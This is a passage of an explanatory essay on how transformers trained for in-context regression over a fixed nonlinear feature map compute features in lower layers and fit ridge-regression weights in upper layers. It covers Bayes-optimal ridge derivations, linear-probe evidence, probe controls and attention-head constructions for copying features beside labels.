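# Transformers trained on in-context regression over a fixed feature map: how lower layers compute features and upper layers fit a linear model

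## The regression task, the best possible predictor and how close trained transformers come

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien"; a large language model continues with "dog". It is hard to find out how a language model does this, because nobody can list the tasks behind its training text or work out the best possible answer to a given prompt. A good part of the research therefore uses small transformers trained only on numerical regression problems, where the experimenter controls the tasks and can use statistics to work out the best answer.

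*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses regression problems in which the label is a weighted sum of nonlinear functions of the input, called features, plus noise. The features are the same in every problem, and only the weights change. A transformer can therefore store the features in its parameters during training, but it has to infer the weights from each prompt. One obvious approach would be to compute the features in the lower layers and fit the weights in the upper ones. It is only worth asking whether trained transformers do this if they solve the problems well.

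### Transformers and in-context regression

A transformer passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the sequence is a token, and the vector at that position after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small ordinary neural network).

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get a query, multiplies the hidden states of that token and all earlier ones by a second matrix to get keys, and takes the inner product of the query with each key. A softmax turns these inner products into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies the same hidden states by a third matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results and adds it to the token's hidden state. Only attention moves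 information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP part processes each token separately by multiplying its hidden state by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinearity, multiplying by another matrix and adding the result to the hidden state. The transformer therefore needs attention to make an estimate from several examples, but not to compute a function of a single input, even a highly nonlinear one.

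Garg and colleagues made in-context learning measurable. They pick a class of functions and, for each prompt, randomly draw one function f from it, along with random inputs. The prompt lists x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and ends with a new input whose label the model must predict. A model learns the class in context up to error ε if its average error over such prompts is at most ε. Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on this task, without any text, and had them predict after every prefix of the prompt, so a single pass tests the model with no examples, one, two and so on.

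A transformer trained on linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs did nearly as well as least squares, the optimal method for this task. With 20 examples, least squares reaches zero error, while the transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006. Memorizing the training tasks cannot explain this, because the best of the 32 million random weight vectors used in training would still leave an error of around 0.2. Another model, trained on just 10,000 distinct weight vectors, reached a similar error, though the best vector in that pool would leave about 0.5.

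The same paper also includes an experiment with two-layer neural networks of 100 hidden units as the function class, with a new network drawn for each prompt. After 100 examples the transformer's error was 0.17, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A network of the same shape, fitted to the prompt's examples with a form of gradient descent, did equally well. Because the hidden units change with every prompt, the transformer can learn during training what such networks are like in general, but not any particular feature. In the task of Guo and colleagues, the feature map stays the same across prompts.

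### One feature map, new weights for every prompt

For each prompt, Guo and colleagues draw a vector w of D weights, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². They then produce the labels by

yᵢ = ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + σzᵢ.

Here the angle brackets stand for the inner product, each input xᵢ is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, zᵢ is standard normal noise and σ sets its size. The feature map Φ, which Guo and colleagues call the representation, turns an input into a vector of D features. For a given transformer, Φ is the same in every prompt, but each prompt has its own task weights w.

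The feature map Φ is a random MLP with L layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix with orthonormal rows or columns, then applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The last step divides the resulting vector by its length, so Φ(x) always has length 1. This MLP defines the task and is separate from the MLP layers inside the transformer. The transformer receives only inputs and labels, not the matrices or the feature values.

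A one-dimensional example illustrates the task. Let Φ(x) = (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)) and w = (2, −1), with no normalisation or noise. The labels then lie on two half-lines that meet at zero and have different slopes. The prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (−2, −2), and the new input is 3. The first example has features (1, 0) and label 2, so the first weight is 2. The second has features (0, 2) and label −2, so the second weight is −1. The new input has features (3, 0), so the prediction is 6, which is correct.

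Someone who did not know Φ might fit a line through the origin to the raw inputs. Its slope is (1·2 + (−2)(−2)) / (1 + 4) = 1.2, and it predicts 3.6. With an intercept, the line passes through both examples exactly but predicts 4.67 instead of the correct 6. The prompt contains no sign of the error, because a line can always fit two points. Predicting 6 requires knowledge of Φ, which can only come from training. Training can't supply the label itself, because w changes between prompts. With w = (−3, 5), the label at the same input is −9.

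Guo and colleagues distinguish in-weights learning, which stores information in the parameters during training, from in-context learning, which infers it from the prompt. A good prediction in this task needs both in one forward pass, whereas earlier studies mostly treated them as alternatives: a network either memorises a mapping from inputs to labels or infers it from the examples. The noise level σ is also part of what the network learns in its weights, since it stays constant throughout a training run and the best fit depends on it. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers as Statisticians* that a transformer trained on linear regression at one noise level is near-optimal at that level but falls short at another.

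### The best possible predictor

Linear regression is a good test of in-context learning because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, statistics already has the natural answers to it. This is also true when the inputs first pass through a fixed feature map Φ, as long as Φ is known.

The measure of success is the risk, the expected squared error on the next label. For squared error the best guess at an unknown number is its mean given everything observed so far. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives this for in-context prediction in general: the optimal predictor is the posterior mean of the function's value at the new input. In the present task the posterior mean has a closed form. Write φⱼ for Φ(xⱼ), and suppose that i − 1 examples precede the input xᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given those examples is proportional to

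exp( −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (⟨w, φⱼ⟩ − yⱼ)² − (1/2τ²) ‖w‖² ).

The sum comes from the noise and the last term from the prior distribution of the weights. The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is again a normal distribution, and its mean sits at its peak. Changing the sign of the exponent and multiplying by σ² turns the search for the peak into this problem: minimise over w

½ Σⱼ (⟨w, φⱼ⟩ − yⱼ)² + ½ (σ²/τ²) ‖w‖².

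This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

ŵᵢ = (FᵀF + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Fᵀy,

where the rows of F are the feature vectors of the past examples and y holds their labels. The noise on the new label has mean zero, so the best prediction is ⟨ŵᵢ, Φ(xᵢ)⟩. Call it the feature-ridge predictor. With no examples it predicts zero. More noise makes the penalty heavier, and a wider prior makes it lighter. In the two-example problem with σ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the penalty is 0.25, the first weight shrinks from 2 to 1.6 and the prediction from 6 to 4.8.

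Guo and colleagues write the estimator in a slightly different form, and there the stated penalty is wrong. They average the squared errors instead of summing them, minimising

(1/(2(i−1))) Σⱼ (⟨w, φⱼ⟩ − yⱼ)² + (λ/2) ‖w‖²,

and say that λ = σ²/τ² gives the Bayes-optimal predictor. But dividing the sum by i − 1 leaves the minimum in place only if one divides the penalty by i − 1 as well. With an averaged loss the optimal value is therefore

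λᵢ = σ²/((i−1)τ²),

which shrinks as examples accumulate. The value σ²/τ² belongs to the summed loss. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, give it for a summed loss, and so do Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, who set τ to 1 and get σ². The slip was already there in the preprint, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), which has the same title as the conference paper.

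As printed, the formula penalises the weights i − 1 times too heavily. This lowers the prediction in the noisy two-example problem from 4.8 to 4. After 40 examples with σ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the effective penalty is 0.4 instead of 0.01. How much this raises the risk depends on how the features are spread. When 40 examples cover 20 feature directions evenly, the optimal risk is about 0.015 and the over-penalised predictor's risk is about 0.041. A well-trained transformer would clearly beat a baseline that weak. Guo and colleagues report that their transformers match the baseline, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in their curves. The mistake matters more for their existence theorem, which fixes one λ for every position in the prompt, while the optimal λ under an averaged loss changes from position to position.

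### The training set-up

The model is a transformer of the GPT-2 family with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and hidden states of width 256, following Garg and colleagues. Inputs have d = 20 entries, each prompt contains N = 41 pairs, and τ = 1. The pairs are arranged as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, which makes 82 tokens. Each label is padded with 19 zeros to match the size of an input. One trained linear map takes every token to width 256, and another reads a single number off the last layer. The model predicts yᵢ at the xᵢ-token, where the causal mask hides yᵢ. One pass yields 41 predictions, the first with no examples and the last with 40, and the training loss averages the squared error over all of them.

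Guo and colleagues train with the Adam optimiser at a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for 300,000 steps of 64 new prompts, or 19.2 million prompts in total, each with its own w. They train a separate transformer for every combination of L, D and σ.

Guo and colleagues draw a new weight vector w each time. If they had reused a small set of vectors, their networks might well have learned that set. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on plain linear regression with a finite pool of weight vectors. With up to about 64 vectors in the pool, the network's error closely tracked that of the Bayesian estimator for the pool, a weighted average of the stored vectors, and the network did badly on tasks from outside the pool. With larger pools, the network moved towards ridge regression, and they place the threshold in their base setting between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors, roughly 16,000 to 33,000.

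### How close the risk comes

Because Φ(x) has length 1 and τ is 1, the noise-free label has variance 1 for any D. Always predicting zero therefore gives a risk of 1 + σ², or 1.01 at σ = 0.1. No predictor can have a risk below σ², because the noise on the next label is unpredictable. The feature-ridge predictor's risk starts at 1 + σ² and falls towards σ² as the number of examples grows.

In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues start from L = 2, D = 20 and σ = 0.1 and vary one quantity at a time. Appendix F.3 of the conference version adds deeper and wider feature maps, and some that apply a simple function to each entry of the input.

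| What varies | Values | Other settings | Trained risk against the Bayes-optimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise σ | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | L = 2, D = 20 | matches |
| Number of features D | 5, 20, 80 | L = 2, σ = 0.1 | matches |
| Depth L | 1, 2, 3, 4 | D = 20, σ = 0.1 | matches |
| Depth L, deep maps | 8, 12, 16 | D = 20, σ = 0.1 | matches |
| Number of features D, wide maps | 100, 200, 300 | σ = 0.1, L printed as 20 | slightly higher |
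| Entry-wise functions | square, exponential, and each combined with leaky ReLU | | matches |

The noise level and the number of features affect the risk more than the depth does, and the formula for the optimal predictor explains why. With 5 features and no noise, five examples generally determine all the weights. With 80 features, the 40 examples in a prompt can determine w along at most 40 of its 80 directions, so some error remains whatever the method. Depth affects the optimal risk only through how the feature vectors spread out. A deep Φ may be far harder to learn during training, but once a predictor has learned it, the remaining problem is still linear regression in D unknowns.

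A 16-layer map is an easier regression problem than its depth suggests, so matching the optimum on it is less impressive. Random ReLU layers make the feature vectors of different inputs more similar. For wide layers, a standard calculation shows that two perpendicular inputs have feature vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 after one layer, 0.5 after two and 0.8 after eight. These figures are rough for the maps here, which are only 20 wide. At a cosine of 0.8, one noise-free example removes about two thirds of the squared error on the next label.

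In the single-map experiments, only the wide maps show a shortfall, which Guo and colleagues call slight. The transformer trained for D = 100 has the lowest risk, while the curves for 200 and 300 coincide. The hidden states, with 256 entries, may be too narrow. The number of features alone doesn't explain the pattern, since 200 features would fit and 300 would not. But the transformer that Guo and colleagues construct in their existence proof stores more than the features at each token and needs a width of 2D + d + 10. That is 230 for D = 100 and 430 for D = 200, so 256 entries would be enough for the first but not the second. This is a hint at most, because a trained network may need less width than the construction. The paper also gives the wide maps a depth of 20, which is probably a slip, perhaps for D = 20 in the neighbouring experiment. If the figure is correct, the wide maps are also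 deeper than the deep ones, and we can't attribute the shortfall to width.

### Why matching ridge does not settle the mechanism

A match in risk says more here than it usually would. Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on every prompt. That cannot happen when one of them is Bayes-optimal. Write ŷ for the transformer's prediction and ŷ* for the optimal one. Since ŷ* is the mean of y given everything in the prompt, the expected squared error splits exactly:

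E(ŷ − y)² = E(ŷ* − y)² + E(ŷ − ŷ*)².

The transformer's excess risk, which *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* calls the Bayes gap, equals the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge regression. A small gap means the two agree on almost all prompts of the kind used in training.

A transformer can closely match a textbook method such as least squares on its training distribution without implementing it, and the two may differ on other prompts. The linear-regression model of Garg and colleagues still predicts well when all the examples lie in one orthant (one fixed pattern of signs) and the new input lies in another, with an error of 0.004 at 40 examples. But multiplying the inputs by 3 raises its error from 0.0006 to 0.58, while least squares still has zero error. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence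 Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems is brittle on unseen distributions of regression targets where gradient descent is not, and takes this as a sign that the network does not run a standard numerical algorithm.

Even if a transformer's predictions always matched those of the best possible predictor, this would not show how it computes them. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the prior variance in linear regression and found in every case that the ridge penalty that best fits the transformer's outputs is the Bayes-optimal one. They note that this identifies which function the network computes, which David Marr called the computational level, but not the algorithm it uses. One can reach the ridge solution by inverting a matrix, by updating an inverse one example at a time, or by taking many small steps of gradient descent. The mechanism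 can also be unexpected. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a very small transformer trained to output the least-squares estimate relied mainly, in some runs, on layer normalisation, the rescaling that transformers apply to hidden states. A further mechanism, still unidentified, improved the fit.

For a feature map the ambiguity goes deeper, because it touches the existence of a feature stage at all. Ridge regression has a second formula that never forms the weights:

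ŷ* = kᵀ (K + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ y.

K contains the inner products of the examples' feature vectors with one another, and k contains their inner products with the feature vector of the new input. In the noise-free two-example problem, K has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, k is (3, 0), and the prediction is again 6. Each entry of K and k is a function of a pair of inputs, so a transformer might learn to compute the entries directly from the raw inputs and combine them with the labels, without writing Φ(x) into a hidden state. Its risk curve would be identical to that of a transformer that computes the features in its lower layers and fits the weights in its upper layers, but only the latter would have to hold Φ(x) in readable form in its hidden states.

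## Lower layers: computing the features at each input

If a transformer computes the features before it fits the weights, its x-tokens should at some layer contain Φ(x), which anyone who knows Φ can check. Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer of modest size can compute a feature map exactly, and they look for Φ(x) in the hidden states of the transformers they trained.

### A transformer that computes a feature map exactly

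The proof builds a network by hand. Each x-token starts as a vector with x in its first d entries, then a zero, then empty space and a few numbers that encode the token's position in the prompt. A y-token has zeros where x would be, followed by the label. The network has to turn x into

Φ̃(x) = s(B_L ⋯ s(B₂ s(B₁x)) ⋯),

where B₁ to B_L are the fixed matrices of the feature map and s is the leaky ReLU, s(t) = max(t, ρt), with ρ = 0.01 in the experiments. The tilde marks the features before the division by their length.

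The MLP part of each layer does the nonlinear work. In the construction it has ordinary ReLUs, and two of them make one leaky ReLU:

s(t) = max(t, 0) − ρ max(−t, 0).

At t = 3, the first term is 3 and the second is 0. At t = −3, the first term is 0 and the second is −0.03. So the MLP's first matrix computes both B₁x and −B₁x, the ReLUs act on all 2D numbers, and the second matrix combines them in pairs into the D entries of s(B₁x). The MLP's inner layer is as wide as the hidden state, so the hidden state needs at least 2D entries.

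After this step, the token holds x with s(B₁x) beside it, but the next round requires s(B₁x) at the front and x removed. A layer can only add to a hidden state, so the old values must be subtracted. One attention head adds s(B₁x) at the front, a second subtracts x there, and a third subtracts the old copy of s(B₁x). These three heads share queries and keys built from the position numbers. For a query at position k and a key at position ℓ, the inner product is k(ℓ − k + 1) if k is an x-token and k(ℓ − k) if it is a y-token. Since ℓ is never larger than k, the product is positive only when an x-token attends to itself. Two further heads move each label from entry d + 1 to entry D + 1 so that it doesn't overlap the features.

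Repeating these steps L times gives Φ̃(x) exactly for every input. Each round runs an MLP and then attention, but a transformer layer runs attention first, so each round spans two consecutive layers. The network therefore needs L + 1 layers, where the attention part of the first layer and the MLP part of the last do nothing.

This step is exact only because Guo and colleagues replace the softmax in the attention formula with a ReLU divided by the number of visible tokens, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The networks they trained used a softmax, which gives every visible token some weight, so those networks could only approximate the step.

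Attention plays no real role here, since the features are a function of a single input. In a second construction, for time series prompts without labels, Guo and colleagues use a single MLP part to write the new features at the front and shift the input to make room. The lemma is best read as an upper bound on the depth a transformer needs. It doesn't predict which layers a trained network will use or show that training finds such a solution.

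The construction also doesn't divide Φ̃(x) by its length, which the experiments require. For a one-layer map with 20 features, this length varies by about a quarter from input to input. Even if a hidden state held Φ̃(x) perfectly, the best constant multiple of it would approximate Φ(x) with a squared error of about 6% of the mean square. Trained transformers can use layer normalisation for this, which the construction lacks. Since s(ct) = c·s(t) for any positive c, just rescaling x to a fixed length before the first matrix would cut the error to about 3%.

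### Linear probes

Guo and colleagues use linear probes to find out what information each layer of a trained network contains. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a linear model fitted to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states at one layer while the network is frozen.

Here the quantity is the feature vector. For each trained transformer, Guo and colleagues generate 2,560 new prompts and record the hidden states after each of the 12 layers. They set 256 prompts aside for testing and use the other 2,304 to fit a matrix W by ordinary least squares, so that Wᵀh comes as close as possible to Φ(x), where h is the hidden state at the x-token. There is one W per layer, shared by all 41 positions in the prompt. The probe error is

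E‖Wᵀh − Φ(x)‖² / E‖Φ(x)‖²

on the held-out prompts, averaged over positions. It is 0 for a perfect readout and 1 for a probe that always outputs zero. They repeat the whole procedure three times and average the results. The 2,304 prompts supply 94,464 hidden states to fit 256 coefficients per feature, so overfitting should be tiny.

The result is meaningful because the readout is linear. Φ(x) is a function of x, so every hidden state that determines x, including the first, contains Φ(x) in some form. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is enough to read Φ(x). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes this linear readability from the mere presence of information. If Φ(x) becomes linearly readable at layer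 4, the network has transformed x nonlinearly by that layer.

A linear map of x can already partly predict the features, so a probe's accuracy on hidden states has to be compared with its accuracy on the raw input. Guo and colleagues include this control in their plots as layer 0.

### How well the raw input predicts the features

For a single leaky-ReLU unit the control can be worked out by hand. Let t be the unit's input, a standard normal number, which is what a one-layer map with orthonormal rows produces. The leaky ReLU is a straight line plus a multiple of the absolute value:

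s(t) = ((1 + ρ)/2)·t + ((1 − ρ)/2)·|t|.

With ρ = 0.01, the coefficients of t and |t| are 0.505 and 0.495, and the mean square of s(t) is (1 + ρ²)/2, or about 0.500. A linear readout without an intercept can fit the t term but none of the |t| term, because t and |t| are uncorrelated. This leaves a mean squared error of 0.495² ≈ 0.245, which is 49% of the mean square of s(t). An intercept can also fit the mean of |t|, leaving only the variance of |t|, which is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. The error then falls to 0.245 × 0.363 ≈ 0.089, or 18%.

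A probe error of 0.18 may thus mean that the network has computed nothing. A similar calculation works for deeper maps if it treats their layers as wide, but its results are rough for layers of 20 units.

| Depth L of the map | Same constant for every input | Linear in x, no intercept | Linear in x, with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
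| 4 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Feature vectors become more alike with depth, so a constant prediction accounts for more of their mean square. At L = 4, a probe that made the same prediction for every input would have an error of only about a third.

The intercept also matters when comparing layer 0 with the hidden layers. The probe formula that Guo and colleagues print has no intercept, though regression software usually adds one. If they did fit the probe without one, the comparison is unfair to layer 0. The raw input has no constant entry, but the map that feeds tokens into the transformer adds a fixed vector to each token, which a probe on the hidden states can use as an intercept. For a four-layer feature map, the error could then fall from about 0.85 at layer 0 to 0.18 at layer 1 even if the network had not yet computed any features. It is safer to compare the hidden layers with the last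 column, where the error is about 0.2 at every depth.

### What the probes find at the x-tokens

Guo and colleagues plot the errors but give no values in the text, so the argument rests on the shape of the curves. At the x-tokens, the error falls through the lower layers and then rises through the upper ones. It is lowest after layer 1 for a one-layer map, layer 3 for a two-layer map, layer 4 for a three-layer map and layer 5 for a four-layer map.

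This shift is the best evidence in the probe results. A linear readout of x does about equally well on all four maps, so differences in the baseline cannot explain why the minimum moves. There is also no obvious reason for a generic mixing of the input to peak later when Φ is deeper. We would expect this pattern if the network computed the map roughly one layer at a time.

The trained networks match the hand-built one closely but not exactly. In the hand-built network, the MLP part of layer L writes the last features, and the extra layer only moves them. A linear probe can read features anywhere in the vector, so it would recover Φ̃(x) perfectly after L layers. In the trained networks, probe error is lowest at layer L for the one-layer map and at layer L + 1 for the others. The additional layer may be needed for normalisation. In a run on time-series prompts with a two-layer map, Guo and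 colleagues find that layer 4 seems to hold the unnormalised features, while the error for the normalised ones keeps falling until layer 6. It remains unclear why the one-layer map needs no additional layer, since its features are normalised too.

The fall in probe error fits Guo and colleagues' construction, but the later rise doesn't, although they see both as in line with it. The hand-built network keeps Φ(x) at the x-token to the end because its last step multiplies the features by the fitted weights, so its probe error would stay flat after the minimum. The trained networks have 256 entries per token to work with, and the training loss doesn't reward preserving the features after their last use. The information may still be there when the error rises, since the rise shows only that a linear readout no longer recovers it.

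For the three-layer map, Guo and colleagues separate the first four positions from the rest. The lower layers compute the features similarly at both, but the upper layers lose them more at the early positions. This difference makes sense if the network uses the features for prediction. With no examples, the optimal prediction is zero whatever the features of the new input are. With three examples, the ridge weights lie in the span of three feature vectors, so only the part of Φ(x) within that span affects the prediction. Later in the prompt, the span is larger, so more of Φ(x) affects the prediction.

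Guo and colleagues also probe transformers trained on other kinds of maps. Computing 300 features takes one layer more than computing 100 or 200. The hidden state has 256 entries, so a linear readout cannot reproduce all 300 features exactly, although most of their variation lies in far fewer directions. For maps that apply a simple function to each entry of the input, such as a square or an exponential, the features are readable within the first two layers.

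The squares are a stricter test than the leaky ReLUs because a standard normal number t is uncorrelated with its square. A linear readout of t therefore recovers nothing of t² without an intercept, and even with one it misses two thirds of the mean square of t². These figures are for plain squares, before any normalisation. Any low probe error on such a map must come from nonlinear computation in the network.

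### When the features appear during training

Guo and colleagues also probe one run, with a two-layer map of 10 features and noise of 0.1, at three points in training. After 2,000 steps, the probes cannot recover the features. After 5,000 steps, the network has begun to store the feature map, and its lower and upper layers start to differ. By 10,000 steps, the errors are lower, but their pattern across the layers is the same. Training in the main experiments takes 300,000 steps, so the division between lower and upper layers appears within the first 2% of a full run.

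The early checkpoint also works as a control, although Guo and colleagues do not present it as one. A linear probe on 256 nonlinear units of a transformer with random weights might approximate Φ(x) fairly well, even though the network has learned nothing. If this explained the later curves, the probe should also have succeeded at 2,000 steps. An untrained network would be a cleaner comparison, because 2,000 steps of training have already changed the weights.

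### Controls for the probe itself

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it has learned rather than what the representation encodes. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on a control task that assigns random outputs to the inputs, so the probe has to learn the assignments itself. They call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control. On part-of-speech tagging, they found linear probes more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

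Random controls also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned each distinct word a random tag, and its probe still predicted the tags with 74.48% accuracy. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode what a random task requires.

For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values among the inputs and reports

1 − (probe error / control error).

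Guo and colleagues report no shuffled control, but it would be too easy a comparison here. With shuffled features, a linear probe can do no better than predict their average, which gives an error of 0.69 for a one-layer map. A probe on the raw input with an intercept gives 0.18. If the probe error at some layer were 0.05, the score would be 0.93 against the shuffled control and 0.72 against the raw input. A linear probe with so few coefficients per feature is unlikely to learn the task by itself, but it may score well because the task is already partly linear in the raw input. The layer-0 control accounts for this, provided it has an intercept.

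Another limitation is that Guo and colleagues probe only the output of whole layers, so their curves cannot show whether the MLP parts write the features, as they do in the construction. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran over 144,000 probes on vision and language models at eight places inside each layer. For vision models, the activations within the MLP part gave the best accuracy in 64.8% of 270 model-dataset pairs, and the layer's output in only 5.9%. Those activations usually have more entries than the layer's output, which gives a linear probe more inputs, so the advantage may not come entirely from better features. Probing inside the layers of these small regression transformers would take little compute and would show at which step each feature becomes readable.

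Depth also predicts probe accuracy less reliably here than in the networks for which Alain and Bengio developed linear probes. They found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, and attributed this to the last layer, which has to separate them linearly. Φ(x) is an intermediate quantity that the output layer never has to produce, so a probe may recover it best at any layer.

### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

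The main objection to all of these results is that a probe may recover Φ(x) from the hidden states even if the network doesn't use it, because a probe measures only the correlation between hidden states and features. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a more convincing account may need causal interventions, in which researchers change the hidden state and observe the output.

In large models, probes and interventions can give quite different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a case in the multimodal model Chameleon-7B where interventions have their largest effect at layer 5, but a probe on the full hidden state is saturated at every layer and so doesn't show where the computation takes place. The feature probes of Guo and colleagues are at least more informative, because the layer where their error is lowest shifts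 with the depth of the map. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model into simpler features. Features chosen by both their alignment with the probe and how they activate flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen by alignment alone.

The fitting method makes this worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the method that Guo and colleagues use. Split the hidden states into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a ridge probe with penalty λ puts on a direction is

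covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where n is the number of samples and λ = 0 gives least squares. If the hidden states barely vary along some direction, a minute covariance with the target is enough to give it an enormous weight. The probe can then predict well from directions that have no influence on the output.

Emneby and colleagues studied a four-layer transformer trained to predict sequences from a known random process. The process is always in one of three states, which can only be inferred indirectly from the sequence, and they used probes to estimate the probability of each state given the sequence so far. The least-squares probe recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.0001, but moving the network's activations along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on its output. A ridge probe, with the penalty chosen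 by how well interventions worked, had a larger error of 0.004, but moving activations along its directions changed the output mostly as theory predicts. Testing on held-out sequences did not expose the least-squares probe's problem, because it still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe there, even though interventions with it still had no effect.

The transformers trained on feature maps may still use their features. Guo and colleagues use the probes only to measure how readable the features are, never to steer the network. But a probe's least-squares error, even on held-out prompts, is weak evidence of whether the network uses the features, and part of a low error may come from directions that the network doesn't use.

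*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) uses a better protocol to test a closely related question, whether a trained network contains the intermediate values of the function it has learned. It fits ridge probes, chooses the penalty on one set of examples and measures the error on another. It also intervenes by replacing the part of the hidden state assigned to one intermediate value with the same part from a different input.

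Such a swap would be easy to score in the regression task because the correct result is known in advance. In the two-example problem from the previous section, the fitted weights are (2, −1), and the new input 3 has features (3, 0), which gives a prediction of 6. Replacing these features in the hidden state with those of the input −2, which are (0, 2), should change the prediction to −2. Guo and colleagues did not run this test at the x-tokens. In their transplant experiment, they instead replaced all the lower layers to test what the upper layers can do without them.

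Even a successful swap would not show which formula for ridge regression the network uses. The kernel formula needs only the inner products ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. If an attention head computed these directly, as the inner product of a query from x and a key from x′, then Φ(x) would be a linear function of the query. This is because, for D inputs x′ with linearly independent feature vectors, the D inner products are each linear in the query and together determine Φ(x) through a system of linear equations. A probe could therefore read Φ(x) from the normalised hidden state that produced the query. So the readable features are evidence against a network that obtains the inner products indirectly, but not against one that computes the features and then applies the kernel formula.

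## Copying: placing features beside their labels

After the lower layers compute the features, Φ(xᵢ) is at the xᵢ-token and the label yᵢ is at the next token. The network has to combine the two to fit the task weights. In the transformer that Guo and colleagues built by hand, an attention head copies each feature vector one token forward, to the token that holds its label. They also probe their trained transformers for signs of the same step.

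### Why a label has to meet its features

Gradient descent improves a guess at the weights in steps. Each step adds a multiple of the sum of (yⱼ − ⟨w, Φ(xⱼ)⟩)Φ(xⱼ) over the examples, so it needs the products yⱼΦ(xⱼ). In the two-example problem from the first section, the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the labels are 2 and −2, so the products add up to (2, −4). If we swap the labels, the products add up to (−2, 4). The weights that fit the examples change from (2, −1) to (−2, 1), and the prediction for the input 3 changes from 6 to −6. But the features still add up to (1, 2) and the labels to 0, so a network that adds up features and labels separately can't distinguish the two problems.

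A single attention layer has this difficulty because a head takes its key and value from the same token. At an x-token both depend on xⱼ, and at a y-token both depend on yⱼ, so no term in the head's sum contains the product of xⱼ and yⱼ. Guo and colleagues conclude that one attention layer is unlikely to carry out even one gradient step on prompts in this format. They trained a one-layer transformer on plain linear regression, and it did about as well as always predicting zero.

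They present the argument as a heuristic, and it has a gap because heads can also select tokens by position. A layer with eight heads could bring the inputs and labels of four examples to the token of the new input, and its MLP could then approximate the products. With 40 examples, this would cover only a small fraction of them.

The kernel formula for ridge regression also requires matching each label with its input, because it multiplies each label by a coefficient that depends on the inputs. The xⱼ-token comes before yⱼ, so the causal mask prevents it from receiving any information about yⱼ. The yⱼ-token is therefore the first that can hold both the input and its label.

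Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that one attention layer can perform a gradient step if each token contains both an input and its label. They then trained a two-layer network without MLPs on prompts that alternate inputs and labels. The network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens.

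Von Oswald and colleagues also measured how strongly the first layer's output at a token depends on each input token. Shortly before the error dropped to the level of one gradient step, the output became sensitive to the neighbouring token but stayed independent of the rest. Tokens in their network can attend to later tokens, so an input's token can copy information from the label that follows it. They infer that the first layer merges each input with its label and the second performs the gradient step. This is stronger evidence than a probe result, because it shows that changing the neighbouring token changes the layer's output.

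### A head that attends only to the preceding token

In the construction, every token carries the numbers 1, k, k² and k³, where k is its position among all the tokens of the prompt. The copying head uses them to build the query (k³, k², k) at position k and the key (−1, 2ℓ + 2, −ℓ² − 2ℓ) at position ℓ. Their inner product is

−k³ + k²(2ℓ + 2) − k(ℓ² + 2ℓ) = k(1 − (k − ℓ − 1)²).

If ℓ = k − 1, the square is zero and the score is k. At every other visible position, the square is at least 1 and the score is zero or negative. The ReLU sets any negative scores to zero, and dividing by the number of visible tokens, k, gives the preceding token a weight of exactly 1 and every other token a weight of 0.

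Take k = 4, the token that holds y₂. Its query is (64, 16, 4).

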